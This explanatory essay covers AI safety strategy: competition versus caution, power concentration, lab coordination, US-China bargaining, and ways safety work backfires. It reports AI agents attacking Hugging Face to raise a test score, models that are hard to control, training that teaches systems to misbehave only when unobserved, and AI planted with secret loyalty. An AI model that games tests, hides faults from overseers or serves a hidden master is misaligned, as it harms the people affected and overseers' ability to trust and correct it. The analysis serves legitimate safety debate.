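In a 2021 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky described two views of what matters most in the transition to transformative AI. People who hold the caution view care most about how carefully people develop the technology. They mainly fear misaligned AI and a hostile scramble between advanced powers, and they think haste makes both more likely. People who hold the competition view care most about who develops the technology first, because the leading country's government and the leading company's managers would make many of the crucial decisions about everything that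 followed. They mainly fear that the wrong people will be in that position.

Someone with the caution view might try to improve relations between the great powers, discourage investment in AI research, and ask companies to think carefully before they publish results or build bigger systems. Someone with the competition view might push for more AI investment in the less authoritarian countries, or help companies whose leaders seem likely to make wise decisions.

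Suppose a donor helps a well-run American company raise a billion dollars. The competition view may be right that this makes sensible people more likely to be in charge. But the caution view may also be right that rivals will raise more money in response, leaving everyone less time to check their systems.

People don't always hold just one of these views. Karnofsky notes that a cautious person might want one country to move fast now, so that it gains a big enough lead to take its time later. He put serious weight on both views and couldn't say which was more useful. The answer depends largely on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, AI will do what its first developer wants, so it matters a great deal who that developer is. This matters less if alignment is very hard, because even the first developer won't control the AI.

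Karnofsky worried that people would overrate the competition view. They get more excited about helping good guys beat bad guys than about avoiding an impersonal disaster, and they are overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favourite company is also lucrative and fun. And people fear falling behind a rival more easily than they fear misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction.

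The competition view could be true even though it is popular and profitable, but we have reason to be suspicious when people who profit from speed say that speed is safest. Companies can also profit from calls for caution. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies that keep their models closed stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones.

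### Takeover and concentration of power

The two views conflict most directly over how many developers there should be. Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explained the problem to 80,000 Hours in 2025. Racing may push developers to take risks, and two companies can agree to slow down more easily than ten, which would have 45 relationships to manage instead of one. A regulator can also watch two companies more closely. So people who fear an AI takeover often prefer few developers.

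Toner replies that if the plan works, a handful of people will end up with an extremely powerful technology, and she thinks history shows that this usually goes badly for everyone else. Safety rules can further concentrate power if only the largest companies can afford to comply.

Power might concentrate even without such rules. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that if AI could do all the work, companies as well as dictators would no longer need other people's cooperation. Ordinary people would then lose the leverage they have from selling their labour. Rich people could also turn money into workers much faster than they can now, by paying for more copies of an AI.

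In one of her examples, a chief executive secretly makes the company's AI systems loyal to them personally, and the company then supplies these systems to the government and the army. In another, a head of state openly has the government's AI trained to obey them instead of the law.

Hadshar also expects slower changes that involve no coup, so preventing coups wouldn't stop them. Elections might continue while biased AI systems help parties choose candidates who suit the big technology companies. Voters without jobs would pick whoever offered the best handouts, and a small group would decide foreign policy and investment.

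Spreading AI widely creates a different danger, because each additional developer might build a misaligned system or fail to stop a terrorist from using one. Toner doesn't think either extreme is a solution. She says people mistake her for an optimist because she resists concentration, but that she is more pessimistic than either side and thinks both dangers may be large. Her best hope is that, with luck, AI will develop gradually enough for others to catch up, without creating any danger that only a central authority could manage.

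In an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, Karnofsky similarly says of the two dangers that "making one better can make the other worse." He adds that almost any AI policy centralises or decentralises power, and so has a high chance of doing harm.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a policy cuts the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but adds one percentage point to the risk of a lasting tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 5%, the policy's benefit and harm cancel out, because a fifth of 5% is one percentage point.

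| Takeover risk without the policy | Takeover risk removed | Tyranny risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 1 point |
| 5% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 1 point |

If the risk of takeover is 50%, the policy removes far more risk than it creates, but if the risk is 0.1%, it creates 50 times as much as it removes. Rob Wiblin told Toner that similarly well-informed people give estimates across this entire range, and that discussion hasn't brought their estimates closer together. So people can agree about what the policy does and still disagree about whether it is very good or very bad.

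More generally, the policy is worthwhile if the takeover risk is greater than

*cw* / *f*

where *c* is the tyranny risk it adds, *w* is how bad tyranny is compared with takeover, and *f* is the fraction of takeover risk it removes. If tyranny were half as bad as takeover, the threshold would fall to 2.5%. If the policy removed only a twentieth of the takeover risk, the threshold would rise to 20%.

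Someone who can't tell which estimate is right can average them, weighting each by how likely it seems to be correct. If 50% and 0.1% seem equally likely, the overall risk is about 25%, and the policy removes about five percentage points of risk while adding one. This person should support the policy even if the pessimists seem to have only a 10% chance of being right.

But nobody can measure the added risk of tyranny either. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 points or 10 points, the average is 5.05 points, slightly more than the 5.01 points of takeover risk that the policy removes. A tiny change in any of these guesses could change whether the policy seemed to help or harm.

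Preventing AI takeover can also increase the risk of tyranny by leaving people in charge more often. If one in ten futures under human control ends in tyranny, cutting the takeover risk from 50% to 40% would raise the chance of tyranny from 5% to 6%, even if the policy did nothing to concentrate power. This increase is not a reason to oppose the policy, because those futures would otherwise have ended in takeover.

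### Would the companies all prefer to slow down?

The prisoner's dilemma is a common explanation for why AI companies don't agree to slow down, even if haste is dangerous. Each company would most like to race while its rival slows down. Its second choice is for both to slow down, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow down alone. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred to slow down together. An agreement that they could enforce would solve the problem.

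Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that the prisoner's dilemma explains almost nothing about AI. He thinks too many of the people involved would rather race even if everyone else would agree to stop. Some don't believe in the risks. Others might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He said that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted and find it easier to hire. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He compared working at Anthropic to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which he said nobody would call defecting.

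This matters for the ethics of working at an AI company. By analogy, if people littered only because others did, each person who littered would add to the problem by encouraging the rest. But if the others would litter anyway, one person's restraint achieves much less.

Karnofsky's job and his wife's stake in Anthropic give him a strong reason to want his argument to be right. That doesn't refute it, but part of his evidence is his knowledge of conversations between leading AI figures, which outsiders can't check.

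Wiblin suggested that the dilemma might have been real around 2019 or 2021, when there were only two or three leading companies and their heads were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought a slowdown then would have achieved little because people had no good use for the extra time. Wiblin also wondered whether company leaders were more frightened than they admitted. Karnofsky said he would be embarrassed if they were, and very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China.

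A year later his position looked weaker. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face and other companies while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, and that it might be necessary to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to do so, as The AI Daily Brief reports. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

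Such support is easy to give, though. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front gains from a rule that keeps everyone in place, and a company behind gains if the leader slows down, so either might praise a slowdown without being willing to give anything up for it.

Companies' actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. In early 2026, after Anthropic had refused some military uses of Claude on safety grounds, the Pentagon stopped using it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, as Karnofsky would predict. But in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model on its own, because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic said its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed its safeguards,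 according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will apparently wait two weeks on its own, but would accept two or three months if its rivals had to wait too. So Anthropic, Karnofsky's employer, seems to face the kind of coordination problem he denied, even if some of its rivals do not.

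The best criticism of the tiger analogy is that Anthropic may speed up its rivals, whereas tigers don't run faster because their prey does. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which it adopts responsible practices and pressures other companies to copy them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that its pursuit of superintelligence also leads others to pursue it, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Karnofsky's case therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, which he has guessed rather than measured.

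The dispute matters less for legislation than for voluntary agreements, because a law can bind a company that would rather race. Karnofsky agrees that AI can be really safe only if everyone has to follow the same rules, but no government can impose such a law on another great power.

### Does a lead over China make an agreement easier?

In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because whoever leads can shape the rules. It says democracies have a large advantage in computing power and that their main task is not to squander it. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI. He also wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and that America can gain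 this time without losing its lead.

A lead is useful partly because a country that is 12 months ahead can devote up to 12 months to safety before its rival catches up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that this isn't nearly enough time. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, so America probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that America is serious. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

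Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. America may not need China's help if it takes one more year, but a 12-month lead won't be enough if it takes five. Toner estimated in September 2025 that China was six to twelve months behind. She also thought America was not on track to prevent China from stealing its best models. A theft could immediately eliminate America's lead in models, though America would still have more chips to run them on.

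A bigger American lead might also change what China is willing to do. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. China might negotiate, or it might spend more, steal more or attack. He also asks why America should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, America's leaders turn down China's offer of a treaty because America is ahead.

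A simple bargaining model suggests that the size of the lead may not matter much for whether two countries can reach an agreement. Suppose America and China are racing, with a 20% chance that misaligned AI takes the future from both. Otherwise, the winner gets the whole future, worth 1. If the countries are evenly matched, each can expect 0.4 from racing, so both should prefer any safe agreement that gives each of them more than 0.4. If America has a 90% chance of winning the race, it can expect 0.72 and China 0.08, so both should prefer a safe agreement that gives America between 0.72 and 0.92. The lead changes the terms, but the range of acceptable agreements is 0.2 wide in both cases, because that is the expected loss from racing.

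Talks can fail if the countries disagree about who is ahead. If America thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and China thinks the race is even, America will demand at least 0.72 and China at least 0.4, which add up to more than 1. If neither government believes that a takeover could happen, neither will expect racing to destroy anything, so they will have little reason to agree. The model also assumes that both sides will keep their promises. A very large American lead could make that harder to believe, because China would have no way to punish America for breaking its word.

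Toner's account of relations in 2025 suggests that mistrust and disbelief were bigger obstacles than the size of the lead. The American and Chinese governments hardly talked and didn't agree on whether superintelligence was possible or dangerous. At talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, America sent technical experts while China sent specialists in handling Americans. Many American diplomats also remembered that China promised in a 2015 agreement to stop stealing companies' trade secrets, and the consensus is that the theft resumed within months. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* therefore proposes using the experience of arms control to design checks that can work between rivals who don't trust each other.

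Staying ahead of China can also concentrate power. Wiblin pointed out that if export controls kept nearly all the computing power in America, countries such as Britain and Australia would be vulnerable to American pressure too. Toner thought this was probably right.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI faced these conflicts in practice in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people wanted to use future frontier models only internally, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

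Keeping a model internal does reduce misuse by outsiders, because criminals can't ask it for help. In April, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of the damage it might do. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model could find tens of thousands of software flaws and write programs to exploit them.

Keeping a model internal does much less to prevent an AI takeover, because the model still works where people build its successors. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already using an unreleased system known as Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it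 safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said only that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Keeping models internal would also concentrate power. A company's AI would give it better research, hacking and strategic advice than anyone else had, and outsiders would struggle to learn what that AI could do. This is close to the gap in capabilities that Hadshar fears, and it would make a model's secret loyalty easier to hide. Some employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and a permanent internal-only policy would leave those executives in charge of the strongest models.

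Some people suggest sharing the benefits through separate products for science, mathematics and business. This would help patients and customers, but the companies would still decide who could use them and for what.

Stopping training would address takeover more directly than withholding a trained model. It would also keep the gap between the companies and everyone else from growing, unless a less careful developer kept training and overtook them. Delaying a model's release for a few months while people build defences against it therefore makes more sense than keeping it internal permanently, especially if outsiders can inspect it in the meantime.

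### Measures meant to reduce both dangers

Wiblin thinks people have put too little effort into finding policies that reduce one danger without making the other worse. One of his candidates is better methods for inspecting AI models. The same method might detect both unintended goals and loyalties that someone planted.

But a company that wants to find accidental goals may not want to find planted ones. A chief executive who planted the loyalty can also decide who gets to look for it. So the method helps against a power grab only if people outside the company can use it.

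Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators some access. Anthropic has committed to letting a team of them, from a group such as METR, work inside the company with access like that of employees. They would check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. This could help with both dangers, but evaluators who can only report problems can't stop them, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement. Amodei wants governments to require the same of every frontier company. The evaluators would then need to be independent of the government as well, because the ruler in Hadshar's other example is a head of state.

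Toner recommends more disclosure by companies and more technical expertise in government. Both would help people notice either danger early, with modest drawbacks. Disclosure might speed up the race a little, because a company that reports a breakthrough also tells its rivals that it is possible.

She also favours using the delay before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and diseases. The first company to build such a capability needs enormous computing power, but within a few years many groups can reproduce it cheaply. Stopping them would take intrusive monitoring of chips and users, and she doesn't think it would work. Stronger defences would let AI spread with less danger, which eases the conflict between preventing misuse and sharing power. But as she says, the delay may be too short, and the idea doesn't deal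 with misaligned AI.

Taxes and competition law could spread the wealth from AI more widely. Toner says they don't solve the safety problems, and breaking up a large company might make those problems worse by creating more developers who have to coordinate.

Limiting how fast AI can improve AI looks more promising, because fast improvement contributes to both dangers. It leaves less time to check each system, and it turns a small lead into a large one. If AI made research five times faster, rather than 70 times as in *AI 2027*, a two-month lead would equal ten months of ordinary work rather than nearly twelve years.

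The limit has to apply to everyone, or the least careful company will gain the lead that the others give up. Enforcing it requires giving an authority the power to inspect every leading developer. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

The length of the wait matters too. If a company took six months to develop each model, and the full wait were added to that time, 14 days would lengthen the process by about 8%. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would lengthen it by a third to a half.

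## How can work meant to make AI safer do harm?

Safety work can increase some other danger, and it can also backfire by worsening what it was meant to improve. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that AI is "a terrible cause to work in" for anyone who wants to go to bed each night sure they did no harm. He thought he could argue with almost anyone who feels certain their own project helps.

### From a good result to a bad outcome

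The most familiar way safety work can do harm is by giving false reassurance. Karnofsky describes how this could happen in Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. A few alarming incidents make people worry about AI. Developers train their systems not to misbehave, the incidents become rarer, and people conclude that the problem is solved. But the training has taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody will notice or nobody can stop them. People then give these systems more power than they would have given systems that misbehaved openly.

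Tests can give false reassurance even about an AI system that isn't hiding anything. Karnofsky compares AI developers to King Lear, who could see how his daughters behaved while he ruled but not how they would behave once he had given them his kingdom.

A project can also crowd out a better one. Suppose one approach to alignment has a 40% chance of working and another has a 60% chance, and the field has only enough people to pursue one. If an impressive early result draws everyone to the weaker approach, the chance of success is 40% instead of 60%, even though the result was genuine and everyone acted in good faith.

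Some safety techniques also make AI more useful. A company that learns how to make its AI follow instructions has a product that more people will pay for, and it can spend the revenue on chips for a more powerful model. Wiblin pointed out that a group that wanted to seize power could use the same technique to make AI follow its orders. Karnofsky raised the possibility that AI systems would turn out wiser and kinder than people, in which case alignment would keep the less sophisticated species in charge forever.

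Warnings about AI can backfire because people find it easier to believe that AI will be powerful than that it will be misaligned. A warning usually has to begin with AI's power, because the danger makes no sense without it. Listeners may accept that part, miss the rest, and rush to make sure that the right country builds powerful AI first. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant cases, though he doesn't name them. He worries most about national security officials, who are used to asking how their country can stay ahead. Vague warnings can also backfire, because people who have heard only that AI is "dangerous" may relax as soon as one of the simpler dangers turns out to be manageable.

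Some people think warnings about AI's dangers have done more harm than good so far by attracting investment to AI. Karnofsky disagrees, but he advises people to stress that a misaligned AI would threaten its own builders, which gives the builders a reason to slow down.

Safety advocates can also make enemies. Nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI, whatever one group is trying to achieve, another is probably trying to achieve the opposite. Clumsy advocacy can strengthen the opposing group. This happens on a small scale too. When Karnofsky hears that someone did great safety work but annoyed one particular person, he silently adds that this "might be the reason we all go extinct", and he has heard many such stories.

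Most of these routes depend on somebody else reacting badly to good work. That makes them easy to imagine and hard to measure.

### Problems that decision-makers can't see

In November 2025, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned the worry about false reassurance into a more precise argument (excerpted in *Quotes*). Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

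Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem with it, but they may well release it with problems they can't see. Solving a visible problem therefore removes one reason to delay the release, which leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on visible problems has low or even negative expected value because, like work that makes AI more capable, it brings the release forward. Work on hidden problems doesn't have this drawback.

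Suppose a company will release a powerful AI as soon as it fixes a visible problem, which will take ten years. Researchers need nine years to solve a hidden problem that could cause a catastrophe. If nothing changes, they will finish in time. But if a donor doubles the effort on the visible problem and the company fixes it in five years, the company will release the AI with four years of work left on the hidden problem.

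If Dai is right, making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. Exposing the problem may be a better use of time than working on a solution, since leaders are unlikely to adopt a fix for a problem they don't know they have. A researcher's work can also go from helpful to harmful once leaders can see the problem it addresses but not other problems. The researcher should then move on, though careers and institutions tend to keep people where they are. Dai came to the argument after feeling oddly unhappy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field, but wanted them to work on problems that others overlooked.

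The argument fails if visible problems don't delay releases. If competition will make the company release its AI in five years either way, fixing the visible problem by then removes a danger without bringing the release forward. One critic thought that only blatant signs of danger would stop a release, and that a responsible company might be right to go ahead if the alternative was to leave AI development to others.

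Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. AI companies sell models that sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, even though everyone can see this problem. But Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, because of hacking abilities that were also easy to see. Leaders seem more willing to wait when a flaw could quickly hurt many people outside the company, so Dai's argument is most relevant to work on such flaws.

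Another critic pointed out that problems can be more or less visible. If leaders only half understand a problem, trying to solve it may be the best way to show them that it is real. For instance, researchers who study deception sometimes train a small AI to deceive, which helps them look for a fix and gives them an example to show a sceptical executive.

A third critic distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that people who make AI more capable could use the same defense. They could say that nearly everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and capable, and that more capable AI does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. The critic thought the cases differed because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing. The difference is real but one of degree, since safety work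 and capabilities research both do harm only through other people's decisions.

Dai's argument is a good reason to ask what is holding up a release before working to remove that obstacle. It doesn't show that work on visible problems is usually harmful. That would require leaders who are cautious enough to wait until the problems they can see are solved, but who don't ask what they might be missing.

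### The unilateralist's curse

People with good intentions and fairly good judgement can still do harm when many of them can act independently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups whose members all want what is best for everyone, and in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member decides alone, and the step happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

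Suppose ten researchers have each discovered a technique that would do more harm than good if anyone published it. Each has a 10% chance of misjudging this. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that somebody publishes is 65%. For *N* people who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The person who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much.

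One of the paper's examples is Australia's rabbits. Many people could have released rabbits there, but there were hardly any wild ones until 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

One mistaken party can also block a good step that needs everyone's agreement. If ten companies all had to join a worthwhile pause, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there would again be a 65% chance that at least one would refuse.

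Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can begin by sharing their evidence. If they can't, each can estimate the step's value assuming that everyone else has decided against it. In one simple model, if only one person can take the step, they should do so if they estimate its value to be above zero. If two people can take it, each should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

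They can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws or holding a vote. If the ten researchers voted on whether to publish, they would mistakenly publish only if at least six of them were wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. In 1974 many American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers, which they did at the Asilomar conference the next year. Someone who can't consult the others can try to imagine how they would vote.

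Voting helps much less if people make the same mistake for the same reason. If all ten researchers relied on the same study, they would be right or wrong together, so their vote would be as likely to be wrong as any one of them.

Some historical cases also count against the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman as further examples of people who did good by defying those around them. It argues that society already punishes dissent heavily and doesn't need another reason to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier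 scholars may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance.

Both sides can be right about different actions. Nobody can take back the weights of a powerful model after publishing them, so a developer that finds all its rivals have declined to publish such weights should hesitate. An employee who wants to expose a danger inside an AI company is more like Ellsberg, because a vote among colleagues who know the same secrets and own the same shares would be a poor guide. Bostrom and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that the vote might include everyone the decision affects. The principle also assumes that people are trying to serve the common good, so it gives a company that mainly wants to win no reason for restraint.

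### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. According to *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected the money itself to do some good, but its case for the grant depended on the influence that came with it. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research.

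Open Philanthropy was right about how important OpenAI would become, but its influence didn't last. Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* recounts that Karnofsky left the board in 2021 and Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, took his place. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, then lost their seats. According to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*, Toner said the dismissal was about the board's ability to supervise the company. The new board said a law firm's review had found no safety concern behind the dismissal.

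Critics objected to the grant from the start. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that its real benefit to OpenAI was a reputation as a safety project. Later critics thought this reputation had encouraged people who cared about safety to work there, and that the money might have sped up AI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so the grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of its costs.

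Karnofsky defended the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad if nothing else changes. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also thought taking part in its early decisions was quite different from simply helping it grow.

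Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy helps to give away, says it is virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. He thinks it would most likely have run short of money sooner, then raised more and created its for-profit company before 2019. He therefore hopes that the grant slowed AI down. Without it, other early funders might also have given more.

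A critic in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model that attracts investors. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, it had a 63% chance of success, and a grant that paid for 30 more would raise this to 73%. But if it could already afford 1,000 draws, success was almost certain and the grant made hardly any difference. Moskovitz pointed out that OpenAI's first funders had promised up to $1 billion. The grant's effect therefore depends partly on how much of that money OpenAI could have used, and partly on whether investors needed to see an impressive model. Moskovitz, who had sat on the board of another AI company, thought that a good story and smaller achievements would have been enough.

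Even with perfect accounts of what happened from 2017 on, one would have to guess how OpenAI would have behaved with a different director, and who would have led the field if OpenAI had grown more slowly. Moskovitz says it is hard to show what difference any board member makes. The people who know most also had close ties to OpenAI. Two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant, but the disclosure doesn't make these people's judgement of the grant's results more independent.

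### Training from human feedback

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so the company did some of the work that Karnofsky had wanted to encourage. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his contributions included foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the better of two answers from an AI model. A second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

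Researchers hoped this kind of training would let them teach an AI aims that nobody could write down as rules. People can fairly easily recognise a helpful or polite answer even when they would struggle to define one. In 2021, Karnofsky included such training among the work he thought would help.

The method also had commercial value. A language model without such training continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Human feedback helps turn it into an assistant that tries to answer. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that was more than 100 times larger. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the same method, and its competitors hurried to release their own chatbots.

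Critics therefore see it as the clearest case of safety research that sped up AI. One reader of Dai's argument thought the method had made the hidden problems worse, which would be more serious than leaving less time to solve them. The method rewards answers that people approve of, so a model can be rewarded for hiding a fault as well as for not having one.

Dai summarises Christiano's defence that working on the visible problem of aligning today's models may be a step towards solving a less visible one, supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Christiano, one of the method's pioneers, has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He said on his appointment that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem", so he doesn't think that the method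 or anything since has solved it.

It is hard to say how much the method sped up AI development. Companies had a commercial reason to make their models follow instructions, and they could have got part of the way by training them on examples of good answers. If somebody else would have built a popular chatbot a few months later, safety researchers lost only those months. The release of ChatGPT also alerted the public and governments to AI. The prominent warnings and the international summit of 2023 came afterward, and might otherwise have come later, when AI was more powerful. Whether the benefit of an earlier warning outweighed the harm of an earlier race depends on how people responded to the warning.

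### Promises about future models

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, which tests AI systems, to develop and promote what they called responsible scaling policies. A company with such a policy says in advance which safeguards it will need if its AI gains certain abilities. For instance, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023.

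Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that his main goals for such policies were to push companies to build safeguards quickly, try out rules that governments might later adopt, and create more agreement about how dangerous AI was becoming. He says a voluntary pause was never a major part of the plan. An advocate of the policies also saw limits to them, arguing in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that they could reduce risk a great deal but couldn't replace regulation.

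Much of this worked. Within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example, and say the frameworks helped form the basis of laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky believes the policy also made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without a written goal. But he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

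The policy did less to create agreement about risk. Anthropic (2026) had expected its models to cross clear thresholds, which it could then show to governments. Instead, the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

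Karnofsky thinks the policy may also have drawn attention away from better security work. Anthropic concentrated on preventing the theft of its models' weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected many duller improvements. He had told 80,000 Hours that if only three of ten companies with similar models can prevent theft, a thief will steal from one of the other seven, but if three can prevent sabotage, the world has three models it can trust.

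The next level of the policy created a worse incentive. It seemed to require protection against hackers working for governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Admitting that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have hurt Anthropic badly, so the company had a reason not to find the dangers that the policy was supposed to make it take seriously.

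In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. It turned stronger protections into recommendations for the whole industry. After further revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

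Many people felt that Anthropic had deceived them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said in almost every conversation on the subject that this was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

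Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, which said the company might relax its commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that the company was responsible for giving people a different impression. The policy gave false reassurance to anyone who took a job there or felt less need for a law because they expected Anthropic to pause.
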